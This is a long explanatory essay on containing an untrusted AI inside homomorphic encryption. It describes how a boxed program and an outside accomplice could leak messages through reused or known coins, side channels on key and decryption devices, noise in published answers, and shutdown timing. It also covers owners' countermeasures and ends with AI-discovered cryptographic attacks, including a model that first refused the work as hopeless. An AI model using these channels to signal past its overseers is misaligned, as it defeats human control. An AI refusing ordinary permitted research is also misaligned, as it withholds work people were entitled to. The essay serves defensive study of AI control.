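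Alice's method resembles a suggestion in the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* that an AI could keep encrypting random things with its own public key until a ciphertext was readable. Another reader replied that encryption is supposed to prevent this, but someone else pointed out that basic RSA doesn't. Basic RSA uses no coins, so anyone with the public key can try one message after another until a ciphertext begins with, for example, 001001. Matching those six binary digits would take about 64 attempts on average.

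Homomorphic encryption does use random coins, and the plan fails as long as they stay secret. To keep them secret, Christiano suggested generating new quantum random numbers for each encryption, or using a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long series of random-looking numbers. The generator's hardware would have to resist eavesdropping, and he considered new quantum random numbers much safer.

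The program can still run the encryption procedure inside the box, with coins it picks itself. Suppose after many attempts it produces a ciphertext with b = 4, which is 000100 in binary and means "yes" in the codebook. The program has these six digits in its memory, but the evaluator stores each digit as a separate ciphertext. The six values of b on the real machine might be 36, 54, 22, 36, 26 and 58. The program chose the digits inside these ciphertexts, but it did not choose the coins that determine how the ciphertexts look from outside.

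### Known or repeated coins

If the accomplice learns the coins, the encryption no longer protects anything. To see why, take a public key that lists four encryptions of 0:

- A: (17, 42) with b = 36
- B: (9, 30) with b = 54
- C: (2, 1) with b = 22
- D: (6, 15) with b = 4

To encrypt a bit, the key holder adds up a random selection from the list, then adds 32 to b if the bit is 1. If the selection, which is the coins, is A and C, the new list is (19, 43), and b is 58 for a hidden 0 or 26 for a hidden 1.

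Anyone who knows the selection can find the bit without the secret key. They encrypt a guess of 0 by adding A and C, which gives 58, and check whether that matches the real ciphertext. If it does, the bit is 0. A public key with four entries has only 16 selections to try, but real public keys have too many entries for guessing to work.

An accomplice who knows the coins for everything that enters the box can therefore read all of it, including the private files. They can then run the program unencrypted on their own computer and read whatever message it produces.

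With the coins, an accomplice who has only an antenna can again read a message from the machine's emissions. For each message the program might send, the accomplice can work out the exact ciphertexts the evaluator would process, run a similar machine on them, and see which recording is most like the real one. The codebook in the first example did not give the accomplice these ciphertexts.

The seed of the generator that produces the coins is just as dangerous, even if nobody gives it away. Suppose the owners seed their generator with the time of day in seconds. An accomplice who knows the date has only 86,400 seeds to try. The accomplice also knows the boxed program's code, so they can test each seed by encrypting part of the code with it and comparing the result with the real ciphertext. Once they find the right seed, they can read the rest.

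Reusing coins is also a mistake. If the key holder encrypts two bits with the same selection, A and C, the ciphertexts are identical when the bits are equal and differ by 32 when they aren't. An accomplice who knows one of the bits from the source code learns the other. *Related Randomness Attacks for Public Key Encryption* (Paterson, Schuldt and Sibborn, 2014) cites several high-profile incidents as reason to believe that randomness failures are endemic in real cryptographic systems.

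### Data that someone wrote with the coins in mind

The coins are also dangerous if someone knows them before writing the data. Suppose an AI can predict which coins the owners will use, and it writes notes for its future self before they put it in the box. For the bit that the owners will encrypt with A and C, it works out that a 0 will give b = 58 (111010 in binary, with four ones) and a 1 will give b = 26 (011010, with three). Like Alice, the AI knows what each alternative will look like from outside, so it can choose the bit that gives the reading it wants the accomplice to see.

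The usual definitions of security don't cover this case. Birrell, Chung and colleagues, in *Randomness-Dependent Message Security*, explain that the standard approach assumes the messages, the keys and the coins are all chosen independently. They prove that no encryption scheme is secure if the message can depend on the coins in any way that someone could feasibly compute. (Black, Rogaway and Shrimpton (2003), in *Encryption-Scheme Security in the Presence of Key-Dependent Messages*, give a similar warning about messages that depend on the secret key.)

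They also offer a partial remedy, in which the encryption software scrambles the coins with a suitable function before using them. Messages can then safely depend on the coins, provided that the calculation linking the two stays below a size set in advance and the scheme uses slightly more random bits than the message contains. It is hard to know how high to set that limit for a superintelligent author.

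Birrell and colleagues point out that programming mistakes could let an attacker see encryptions of messages that depend on the coins. In a box, for example, a bug might copy leftover coins from the key holder's memory into the next file before the key holder encrypts it. The simplest precaution is to finalize the boxed program and its data before generating the coins, and to erase the coins once the encryption is finished.

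### Generators and software from an untrusted author

An accomplice could also tamper with the key-generation program so that its public keys look normal but let anyone who knows a hidden trapdoor calculate the secret key. That trapdoor is a shared secret that would help, because it is connected to the key. Adam Young and Moti Yung began research on deliberately sabotaged cryptography in the 1990s, calling it kleptography. Bellare and colleagues mention random-number generators with similar back doors, where one leaked value can reveal later keys.

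Testing the output may not expose a good back door, so the owners have to be careful about where the generator comes from. One precaution is to combine random numbers from several independent sources, for example by XORing them bit by bit. The combined numbers are random as long as one source is truly random and the others have no access to its output.

The encryption software needs the same care, because it handles the readable program and the coins. Given the coins, encryption has only one correct output, so the owners could run two independently written programs with the same coins and check that the ciphertexts match. Bellare and colleagues warn that harmless-looking source code isn't a guarantee, because somebody might have sabotaged the compiler that turns it into machine instructions. They also note that sabotaged encryption software could leak a key by varying when it sends its ciphertexts,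 which comparing the ciphertexts wouldn't reveal.

Like a virus on the evaluator, the evaluation software can't read the boxed program's thoughts, even if the accomplice wrote it. But it would be a bad idea to let the AI write this software before going into the box, because the software runs unencrypted, with full control of the machine. It could contain any message the AI wanted to send when it wrote the code, or even a second copy of the AI, which would be free to signal.

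Malicious evaluation software could also trick the key holder into decrypting part of the secret key. If the key holder has agreed to decrypt one bit of the program's answer, the software could replace the encrypted answer bit with an encrypted bit of the secret key, taken from the evaluation key. If the owners publish the decrypted bit, they reveal that bit of the secret key.

They can catch this by repeating the evaluation on a second machine with independently written software. If the evaluation uses no random numbers, or both machines use the same ones, all the ciphertexts should match. This doubles the computing needed for an evaluation that is already very slow.

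### Secure enclaves, where repeated values show

Unlike homomorphic encryption, secure enclaves (also called trusted execution environments) compute on readable data, though they may look like a much faster alternative. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The processor decrypts the data it needs, runs the program on it, and encrypts the results before writing them back to memory.

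This memory encryption doesn't use fresh randomness each time, so the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same ciphertext, according to AMD's technical guidance on its encrypted virtual machines. Someone who watches that place can see when a value changes and when an earlier value returns. *CipherGuard* (2025) explains that, with enough observations, an observer can match ciphertexts to the data they encrypt.

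*CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the first such attack. It broke widely used cryptographic software running on AMD's system, even though the software was carefully written to avoid any timing that depended on secrets. *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* (Li, Wilke and colleagues) found that the problem wasn't limited to the part of memory used in the first attack. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues) reports that the problem threatens every enclave with this kind of encryption.

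Some processors make the ciphertexts harder to see. According to Wilke's dissertation, Intel's enclaves stop other software on the machine from reading them, while AMD's SEV-SNP only stops it from changing them. AMD has since added a feature that hides them from software too. But in 2025, researchers built a device for under $1,000 that can inspect all the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that they extracted secret keys from both Intel and AMD systems, including AMD systems with the new feature on. SC Media links the attack to the same lack of randomness.

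Ciphertexts can repeat across memory locations as well as over time. *Shadows in Cipher Spaces* (2025) examines enclaves made by the Chinese company Hygon, where identical pieces of data close together in memory can have identical ciphertexts.

A shared codebook would work in enclaves like these. The program could signal by either repeating an earlier value or writing a new one, and an accomplice who sees the ciphertexts would know from the codebook where to look and what each choice meant.

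The homomorphic evaluator writes a new ciphertext to every cell in each cycle, whether or not the value inside has changed. The boxed program can repeat a value any number of times, but an accomplice without the key or the coins can't detect the repetition.

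## Where plaintext or the key meets hardware

The proof covers the evaluator, which handles only ciphertexts and public keys. A working box also needs a device that generates the keys, encrypts the program and, if the owners want an answer, decrypts it. That device belongs to the key holder, and each step involves the secret key or readable data. An accomplice who could measure the device's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions might learn things that can't be learned from the evaluator's.

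### Encrypting the program

In 2022, Aydin, Karabulut and colleagues at North Carolina State University published *RevEAL*, which they describe as the first side-channel attack on homomorphic encryption. They measured the power consumption of a small processor while it encrypted data with version 3.2 of SEAL, Microsoft's open-source homomorphic encryption library. The processor ran at 1.5 megahertz, about two thousand times slower than a typical laptop.

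The researchers looked for the small random errors that SEAL adds to each ciphertext. These errors are part of the encryption coins, and anyone who knows them can calculate the message. SEAL ran different instructions for positive errors, negative errors and zeros, and each case had a recognisable power pattern. The researchers first recorded 220,000 examples to learn the patterns. They could then get the sign of every error right from one recording of an encryption, along with less certain estimates of the sizes. They calculated that recovering the message would then take about 2^4.4 (roughly 21) operations instead of 2¹²⁸. With the signs alone, it would have taken about 2⁸⁴.

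In the researchers' paper, the attack is on the user's own device, which encrypts the data before a cloud server does the homomorphic evaluation. The headline of the university's press release, *Researchers Show They Can Steal Data During Homomorphic Encryption*, sounds as if the data leaked while a computer was working on it in encrypted form, because "homomorphic encryption" is the name of both the whole method and its first step. According to the text of the release, the researchers read the data "as it is being encrypted".

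No published study seems to have recovered plaintext from the emissions of evaluation alone. Such a result would be much bigger news than the headline, because the reduction shows that it would break the encryption scheme itself.

### Generating the keys

Microsoft replaced the vulnerable code in version 3.6 of SEAL. *Leaking Secrets in Homomorphic Encryption with Side-Channel Attacks*, by Aydin and Aysu, then reported a different leak in version 4.1, which occurs while the library generates a secret key. Each number in the key is −1, 0 or 1, and the library converts these numbers into another form. The researchers identified each number from a single recording of the conversion with 98.3% accuracy, or 98.6% when the compiler had optimised the code. An attacker would then have about 60 or 70 mistakes to correct in a key of 4,096 numbers.

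They also tried inserting random delays between the operations, a common defence, but this didn't stop the attack. However, they ran only the relevant part of the library, on a slow microcontroller, and expect faster hardware to be noisier and harder to attack.

Newer designs for the user's side also leak. In hybrid homomorphic encryption, a small device encrypts its data with a fast conventional cipher, and the server converts the result into homomorphic ciphertexts. In *Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption Resistance to Side-Channel Attacks*, Pace, Pelletier and Vaudenay (2026) recovered the 2,048-bit key of Elisabeth-b4, a cipher made for this purpose, from 35,000 power recordings.

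### What these leaks would mean for a box

The boxed program isn't running when the key holder generates the keys, so it can't influence that step. But if the accomplice gets the secret key, the program can signal as freely as it could on an ordinary computer, because the accomplice can decrypt everything the evaluator stores.

Encryption is slightly different, because the device is processing the program itself as data. An AI that helped write the program could arrange its code so that blocks full of ones alternate with blocks full of zeros, and an accomplice measuring the encrypting device could read the pattern. This could send only a message that was already in the code, not anything the program learned later. A leak of the coins is more serious, since it exposes the private files as well.

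The owners can prevent both leaks by generating the keys and encrypting the program in a shielded room. If they encrypt new files or sensor readings during the run, the encrypting device has to stay protected until the run ends.

Shielding requires the owners to think of every way the device might leak, just as Lampson's masking required a complete list of channels. Encryption was supposed to remove this problem. It is smaller here, though, because the device does a short, simple job with software that the owners can inspect, and the AI doesn't control the device.

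### Decrypting an answer

To decrypt a ciphertext, the key holder's device computes b − a·s, so it handles the secret key and the program's answer at the same time. Neither study of SEAL tested decryption, but both describe attacks on it as fairly straightforward extensions of earlier work on similar schemes. Decryption is also easier to attack in one respect, because a device uses the same key for every ciphertext it decrypts, which gives an attacker many recordings to work with. Encryption uses new errors each time, so the attacker has only one recording of them.

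When the owners decrypt an answer, the boxed program regains some influence over the outside world. If the answer is one megabyte long, the program can fill some parts of it with ones and others with zeros, and the decrypting device will probably draw different amounts of power as it processes them. An accomplice who could measure the device might read a message in the pattern of its power use, even if the owners never opened the file.

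If the emissions depend only on a d-bit answer, they can carry at most d bits of information. Christiano's procedure first decrypts a single bit, which could carry a one-bit message.

But the emissions may also depend on the secret key. If the accomplice can recover the key from them, he can decrypt the program's whole memory, however short the answer is. An accomplice who has taken over the evaluator could make this more likely by sending the key holder specially made ciphertexts. Hertzbleed used a similar method, sending specially made messages to a server. The boxed program can't do this on its own, because it can't choose what its ciphertexts look like from outside.

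The decrypting device therefore needs the same shielding as the encrypting device. It should also decrypt a fixed number of ciphertexts at a fixed time, so that its schedule doesn't depend on what they contain.

### Publishing results

Even with perfect shielding, the owners will want to use the program's answers. If they publish k bits per run, the program can choose between 2ᵏ messages each time, and over r runs it can send r × k bits. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a 1,679-bit message into space. It included the numbers from one to ten, the chemistry of DNA and a picture of a human being. A boxed program whose owners published one bit a day could send as many bits in less than five years.

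The program could do much more with those bits if it had its own secret key, which it can read if the interpreter copies the evaluation key into its memory. It could then publish one bit of the key per run. If the key had 1,024 bits and the owners used it for every run, the accomplice would have the whole key after 1,024 runs. They could then decrypt all the ciphertexts they had saved, which might contain gigabytes of messages.

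Owners can prevent this by generating new keys for each run and publishing far fewer bits per run than the key contains. The program can still send its k bits each time, but the bits from different runs can no longer be combined into a key.

### Answers that contain more than the answer

Decryption can also reveal more than the owners intended, because a ciphertext's error depends on how the evaluator produced it. Suppose a boxed program in the toy scheme with q = 64 uses a multiplexer to choose between two encrypted bits, and the multiplexer passes on the error of the bit it selects. Both bits are 1, but the first has an error of 9 from a long calculation, and the second has an error of 1. When the key holder computes b − a·s, they get 41 if the program chose the first bit and 33 if it chose the second.

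Both numbers are nearer to 32 than to 0, so both decrypt to 1. But anyone who sees the number before the key holder rounds it can tell which choice the program made. The error can be anything from −15 to 15, so the unrounded number has 62 possible values, and a one-bit answer can carry almost 6 bits. Real schemes use a much larger q, which leaves room for more bits.

*mmFHE* (2026), which describes a system for analysing encrypted radar data, warns that the amount of noise in a ciphertext can depend on which branch a computation took, and so might reveal the branch.

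The accomplice can't see this error in the evaluator's ciphertexts without the secret key. But the key holder might read a message that the owners never meant to let out, and so might anyone who can measure the decrypting device or read its log files.

One remedy is noise flooding, which adds a random error large enough to hide the original one. The toy scheme's q is too small for this, so this example uses a q of 1,048,576. A hidden 1 now adds 524,288 to b, and decryption works as long as the error stays below 262,144. Before decrypting, the key holder adds a random whole number between −100,000 and 100,000 to b. An original error of 9 or 1 then becomes one of 200,001 equally likely values, and the two ranges of values are only 8 places apart. Someone who sees the unrounded number can be sure which choice the program made only if the number falls where the ranges don't overlap, and the chance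 of that is about 1 in 25,000.

Real schemes need a much smaller chance. In *CPA-D insecurity of exact FHE schemes*, Stehlé recommends noise at least 2^(λ/2) times as large as the worst possible error, where λ is the security level. At λ = 128, that is a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. To fit this much noise, the owners have to increase q, which slows the whole computation.

Sanitisation aims for the same result but adds less noise at a time. It turns a ciphertext into one that looks like a new encryption of the same bit, even to someone with the secret key. In 2016, Léo Ducas and Damien Stehlé proposed doing this by alternating between bootstrapping, which shrinks the error, and adding a moderate amount of random noise. Each round makes the error depend less on how the ciphertext was computed.

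Both methods require random numbers that neither the program nor the accomplice knows. Flooding is simple enough for the key holder to do on their own device. If the evaluator does the sanitising, an accomplice who has taken over the evaluator can skip it.

### When an approximate answer reveals the key

In the toy scheme, the key holder rounds the error away before publishing anything. CKKS, a popular scheme for calculating with decimal numbers, can't do this because it treats the encryption error like a rounding error and leaves it in the last digits of the answer. This makes CKKS efficient for tasks such as running neural networks, where small inaccuracies don't matter.

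Li and Micciancio (2020), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that these last digits can reveal the secret key. The toy scheme shows how. Take two encryptions of 0 from earlier, (17, 42) with b = 36 and (2, 1) with b = 22. Suppose the key holder decrypts both and publishes the unrounded results, which are 1 and 1. Everyone can now subtract these errors from the two values of b:

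17s₁ + 42s₂ = 35 mod 64

2s₁ + s₂ = 21 mod 64

The second equation gives s₂ = 21 − 2s₁. Substituting this into the first gives 3s₁ = 15 mod 64, so the secret key is s₁ = 5 and s₂ = 11. This works because the key holder has published the errors, and learning with errors is difficult only when the errors are secret.

The attacker in this example saw two honest encryptions and their honest decryptions, already knew that both messages were 0, and didn't tamper with anything. Chosen-plaintext security doesn't cover this situation, because the attacker in its definition doesn't see any decryptions.

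Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, where the D indicates that the attacker sees decryption results. It extends the left-or-right game by letting the attacker choose computations for the key holder to run on the ciphertexts, and ask for a result's decryption if the left and right messages should give the same answer.

The decryptions should be useless to the attacker, who can work out each answer in advance. For a box, the left message could be a harmless program and the right message the boxed program, both written to answer "yes". If the scheme has IND-CPA-D security, publishing the "yes" doesn't help the accomplice tell which program ran.

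### Exact schemes that occasionally make mistakes

Li and Micciancio claimed that schemes with exact answers automatically have this stronger security if they have ordinary chosen-plaintext security. In 2024, Cheon, Choe and colleagues pointed out in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* that the proof works only if decryption practically never gives a wrong answer. Most software for exact schemes doesn't guarantee this because, to run faster, it uses estimates of how errors usually grow instead of strict limits on that growth.

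The toy scheme shows how an attacker can exploit such estimates. Take the encryption of 0 with a = (17, 42), b = 36 and an error of 1, and add 32 copies of it together. If the 32 errors were independent, each 1 or −1, they would mostly cancel out and typically total about 6, safely below the limit of 16. But every copy has the same error, so the total is exactly 32, and the result decrypts to 1 instead of 0. With an error of 2, the total would be 64, which wraps round to 0, and decryption would give the right answer. The attacker can therefore infer from the wrong answer that the error was odd. More queries like this reveal the rest of the error, and enough errors reveal the key.

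Cheon and colleagues used this idea to recover the secret key of an exact scheme run with its default settings in OpenFHE, a widely used open-source library. They also attacked TFHE-rs, Zama's library, which keeps errors small by bootstrapping after each operation. A bootstrap failed about once in 2⁴⁰ attempts, so a single processor core would take about 300 years to produce one failure. The researchers simulated the failures instead and recovered the whole key from 256 of them. Producing that many real failures would take a single core about 77,000 years, though an attacker could divide the work between many machines.

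A long run makes such failures much more likely. At a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ per bootstrap, a program that needs 2³⁵ bootstraps would have about a 1 in 32 chance of at least one failure. Cheon and colleagues show that publishing decrypted results increases an attacker's advantage by at most the number of results times the chance of a wrong result. For a box, that chance must include a failure at any point in the run, so the owners need a failure rate far below 2⁻⁴⁰ per bootstrap.

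### Repairs and further attacks

For approximate schemes, the usual fix is to add noise to the decrypted answer before anyone sees it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues, in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, showed how to turn any approximate scheme with chosen-plaintext security into one with IND-CPA-D security. They used techniques from differential privacy, which studies how much noise a published statistic needs to protect the people in the data. The noise makes answers less accurate, and Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, looks for ways to use less of it.

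New attacks have continued to appear. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, found an attack on a newer kind of bootstrapping and proposed a general fix. Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026), in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes*, proved that a scheme can't have IND-CPA-D security if it adds hidden numbers by adding their ciphertexts, as the toy scheme does, and allows such additions without bootstrapping straight afterwards. This applies to the basic versions of most schemes in practical use. The team also recovered the full key of one variant of CKKS in OpenFHE within hours on an ordinary laptop.

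This is less of a problem for owners who want to publish an answer from a box, because they choose one computation, the interpreter's fixed schedule, before the run starts. In the IND-CPA-D game, the attacker chooses the computation, and can ask for 32 copies of the same ciphertext because they know the software wasn't set up for it. The owners can calculate the largest error that their schedule could produce with any hidden data, and pick a q large enough that decryption never fails. Strict limits like this require larger ciphertexts and more computing time than estimates do.

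The key holder must also be sure that the evaluator ran the right computation, since an accomplice who controlled the evaluator could run a different one. Repeating the evaluation on a second machine and comparing the ciphertexts would reveal the change, but some defences add random numbers during evaluation, which make the ciphertexts differ even when both machines run the same computation. Smart and Walter (2025), in *Reactive Correctness, sINDCPA-D-Security and Deterministic Evaluation for TFHE*, show how to remove this randomness for the scheme TFHE while keeping a stronger form of IND-CPA-D security. Their proof treats a hash function as perfectly random, a common simplification in cryptography.

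Some systems avoid the issue by keeping the answers private. In *mmFHE*, only the user's trusted device decrypts anything, and the cloud server never receives the results. A box whose key holder never acted on the answers would be just as safe, but it would have little use.

### Reacting to what the program says

Owners can also leak decrypted information by reacting to it, for example by rerunning a computation whose answer makes no sense. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* describes how a dishonest server can use such reactions to recover a client's secret key. The server returns ciphertexts to the client and sees only whether the client accepts them. It starts with the client's public encryption key and shifts one part of it to get a ciphertext that contains the secret key. It then uses other public keys to build ciphertexts that each test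 one number of the secret key. The client accepts the ciphertext if the number is 0, because the decrypted value is small, and rejects it if the number is 1 or −1, because the value is too large. A second test finds the sign of each nonzero number.

The attack recovered all 4,096 numbers of the key in every trial, using about 6,800 responses and 30 seconds. No method could do it with fewer than about 6,500 yes-or-no responses, because the key contains that many bits of information. Some systems speed up their calculations by using keys made almost entirely of zeros. When only 32 of the 4,096 numbers weren't zero, the attack needed 338 responses and less than a second of extra calculation. The server also disguised each ciphertext with fresh randomness, so the client couldn't spot the attack by looking for repeated or similar requests. The client could still notice that it was rejecting an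 unusual number of answers.

An accomplice who controls the evaluator can build these ciphertexts. The boxed program can't, but it can still trigger reactions through its answers. Suppose the owners decrypt a warning bit every hour and switch off the machine if the bit is 1. The program controls the bit, so it can choose when the machine switches off. Over 1,000 hours, it has 1,001 options, including never setting the bit, so it can send almost 10 bits to anyone who can see when the machine stops. The owners' safety check therefore creates the same leak as a visible stopping time.

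An accomplice watching the building can also learn something about an answer from what the owners do after reading it, such as calling an emergency meeting, hiring more guards or canceling the next run.

The server's attack works only if the key holder decrypts ciphertexts that the evaluator supplies, checks the results, and then does something visible that depends on the check. The owners can prevent the last step by reacting the same way whatever the answer is. They could always complete the scheduled run, never retry, and wait until the evaluator is off before decrypting anything. They can still stop the run for reasons that don't depend on decrypted data, such as a fire alarm or a power cut. Anything they do later because of the answer counts as publishing it, so they should include it in the number of bits they are willing to release.

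### Keeping the key away from the evaluator

The reduction assumed that the evaluator's emissions are a function of the public keys, the ciphertext, the evaluator's random numbers and noise. If the key holder's device is on the same power supply, what it does with the secret key can affect the voltage at the evaluator. The function then becomes

E = L(pk, evk, c₀, r, noise, sk)

where sk is the secret key. The attacker in the chosen-plaintext game doesn't have sk, so they can no longer produce the same emissions with their own machine. An accomplice might be able to read the real emissions without being able to help the attacker win the game, which means the proof no longer applies.

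This doesn't show that the program can signal, because the key's effect on the emissions might be too small or too muddled to use. But the owners would have to measure the effect to find out, and they could overlook something. There seems to be no published test of a homomorphic evaluator that shares its power supply or sensors with a decrypting device.

This could go wrong in two ways. The accomplice might recover the key from the shared power line and decrypt everything they had recorded. Or the emissions might depend on the key and a ciphertext together and reveal a hidden bit directly. For example, the total power draw might depend on b − a·s while the key holder's device is decrypting. In the second case, the boxed program could signal through the emissions, and its codebooks and error-correcting codes would become useful again.

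Handling the secret key on the same processor as the evaluation would be worse. The Hertzbleed experiments showed that a processor's speed can depend on the data it is processing, so work on the key could slow the evaluation. Shared sensors are also dangerous because they can pick up traces of the key and pass them to the program as input.

The owners could put the two devices in different buildings with separate power supplies. They could also run them at different times, so that the key holder generates the keys, encrypts the program, then switches off its device and stores it somewhere safe until the evaluator has finished. If the owners never intend to decrypt anything, they can destroy the secret key before the run.

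The key has to stay secret after the run too, because an accomplice who has saved the evaluator's ciphertexts can decrypt them if the key leaks, even years later. The key holder should erase the key after decrypting the answer.

| Where the leak occurs | What the accomplice could learn | The boxed program's influence | What removes the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key generation | The secret key, and so everything on the evaluator | None | Generating the keys in a shielded room |
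| Encryption | The coins, the program and any private files | Only through patterns already in its code or data | Shielding the device whenever it encrypts |
| Decryption | The answer, its noise, or the secret key | It chooses the answer and can affect the noise | Shielding, a fixed schedule, and flooding or sanitising first |
| Published answers | k bits per run, which add up over many runs | It chooses all k bits | Publishing nothing; a small k and new keys for each run only limit the leak |
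| Noise in published answers | Extra information about the computation, or the secret key | It can affect the noise through the choices it makes | Rounding exact answers, flooding approximate ones, and preventing decryption errors |
| Reactions to decrypted data | One bit or more per reaction, and the secret key if the accomplice controls the evaluator | It can trigger reactions through its answers | Reacting the same way whatever the answer is |
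| Shared power, processors or sensors | Possibly the secret key or hidden bits; the proof gives no limit | Possibly a working signal | Separating the key from the evaluator, and erasing it after use |

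## How firm the hardness assumption is, and what other schemes offer

Even if the owners isolate the key perfectly, the box still depends on learning with errors being a hard problem. The boxed program's message is still in the machine, and encryption only ensures that reading it would take too much computation.

In the toy scheme, for example, an accomplice can try every possible secret key on the four encryptions of 0 in the public key and check what error each one leaves. Only (5, 11) leaves an error of −1, 0 or 1 in all four, so it must be the secret key. A real key of 1,000 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, has about 10⁴⁷⁷ possible values, too many for anyone to try. Normally, though, only one of them fits the public key.

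The public key and a ciphertext therefore determine the plaintext. An accomplice with unlimited computing power might not need the ciphertext if the emissions revealed enough about it. They could try every message with every set of encryption coins, calculate what the evaluator would emit in each case, and pick the message whose predicted emissions best matched their recording.

Cryptographers call secrecy computational if it holds only against observers with limited computing power, and information-theoretic if it holds even against observers with unlimited computing power. Homomorphic encryption offers computational secrecy.

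### Recordings that become readable later

An accomplice who stored recordings of the emissions could read them years later if someone broke the scheme or the key leaked. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the same worry about government data. Adversaries could steal encrypted data and hold it until they can decrypt it.

If someone broke the encryption in thirty years, they would be able to read anything the boxed program had written in its own memory, including a message meant for them. The program needs no special technique to leave such a message. The scheme therefore has to stay secure for as long as the message would be dangerous, which may be much longer than the program runs.

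Destroying the secret key protects the owners against the key leaking, but not against someone breaking the scheme. Shielding the evaluator and erasing its memory afterwards would help in both cases, because an attacker needs a recording to decrypt. Shielding isn't part of the proof, but is a sensible precaution in case the proof's assumption is false.

### A program that can break its own encryption

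The proof counts the boxed program's own computation as part of the attacker's, so it assumes that the program can't solve learning with errors quickly. If the program discovers a fast way to do so, the proof no longer rules out a signal.

This doesn't mean the program can send one, because its discovery is still encrypted and an accomplice would need the discovery to decrypt it. But the owners would have lost their guarantee without knowing it.

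A more direct danger is an accomplice who also has the method. The AI might have taught it to them before being boxed, or another AI might have found it independently. Such an accomplice could decrypt the evaluator's memory without help from the boxed program.

### Why cryptographers trust learning with errors

Learning with errors is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Without the errors, the values of b would form a lattice point. The errors move that point slightly off the grid, and finding the secret key means finding the nearest lattice point.

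Regev's 2005 paper gave a strong reason to think that this is difficult. Some problems in cryptography are hard only for well-chosen examples. A large number is easy to factor, for instance, if it is the product of two primes that are very close together. Regev proved that any efficient method for solving random examples of learning with errors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the much-studied problem of finding fairly short vectors in any lattice, including the hardest ones. Cryptographers call this a worst-case reduction.

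But the theorem concerns only approximate solutions to the lattice problem, which may be easier to find than exact ones. Regev's reduction needs a quantum computer, though later researchers found classical versions for some cases. The reduction is also asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as keys grow and gives little assurance about any particular key size. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) criticises a defence of a lattice-based standard. That defence relied partly on a reduction of this kind, but included the caveat that the reduction was asymptotic.

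Designers therefore choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would take. Most of these attacks use lattice reduction, which starts with long vectors that describe a lattice and gradually replaces them with shorter ones. It works on a block of vectors at a time, and larger blocks give shorter vectors but take much longer. A common estimate for a block of size β is 2^(0.292β) operations. If breaking a scheme requires blocks of size 440, that is about 2¹²⁸ operations. Known quantum methods reduce this to about 2¹¹⁴.

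Homomorphic schemes need a large q so that errors have room to grow, but a large q makes the secret easier to find, so designers compensate with longer keys. According to standard tables, a key of 4,096 numbers has 128-bit security if q is at most 109 bits long, and a key of 8,192 numbers has it if q is at most 218 bits long.

These estimates assume that nobody finds a fundamentally better method. In April 2024, Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, claimed in a paper to have found one, an efficient quantum algorithm for learning with errors that works when q is large enough compared with the errors. Homomorphic schemes would have been more exposed than ordinary encryption because of their large q. About a week later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in one step of the algorithm. Chen confirmed it and said he didn't know how to fix it.

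Another claim came in 2026, when Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, announced a fast solution to the dihedral coset problem, in which a quantum computer has to find a hidden symmetry. The problem is closely related to lattices. *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM's Foundation a New Quantum Target* (2026) reports a proof by Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng that a version of learning with errors is equivalent, for quantum computers, to a version of the coset problem. It also describes Simon's own proofs as only sketches. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then published a theorem that seems to block his approach, and they know of no way round it. Simon posted a revised paper in October, but the three have not withdrawn their theorem.

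### What AI found in July 2026

Human researchers made all these attempts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview developed with little human help.

One attack was on HAWK, a method for signing messages that had passed two rounds of review in a competition run by the US standards institute, NIST. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The work took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. One copy of the model discarded the decisive idea before another found a way to use it.

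According to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK team confirmed that the attack roughly halved the block size needed for lattice reduction, and withdrew from the competition the day after the announcement. By the estimate above, halving the block size reduces the number of operations to its square root, so 2¹²⁸ operations become 2⁶⁴.

HAWK and learning with errors both involve lattices, but HAWK relies on a different problem, lattice isomorphism, in which the attacker has to work out how two descriptions of the same lattice are related. In a two-dimensional version, the secret key could be the pair of vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1), which together generate the grid of all whole-number points. The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The attacker has to find whole-number vectors with these measurements. The measurements contain no added errors,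 and the attacker already knows that the lattice is the ordinary grid.

The attack exploits a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that earlier researchers hadn't used. It offers no way to remove the errors from learning with errors, and Anthropic says the attack doesn't affect lattice-based cryptography in general.

The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for data. Full AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and the weakened version uses 7. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which is impractical. The model at first refused to work on the problem, on the grounds that no improvement was possible. It then found the attack in about a week, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking it.

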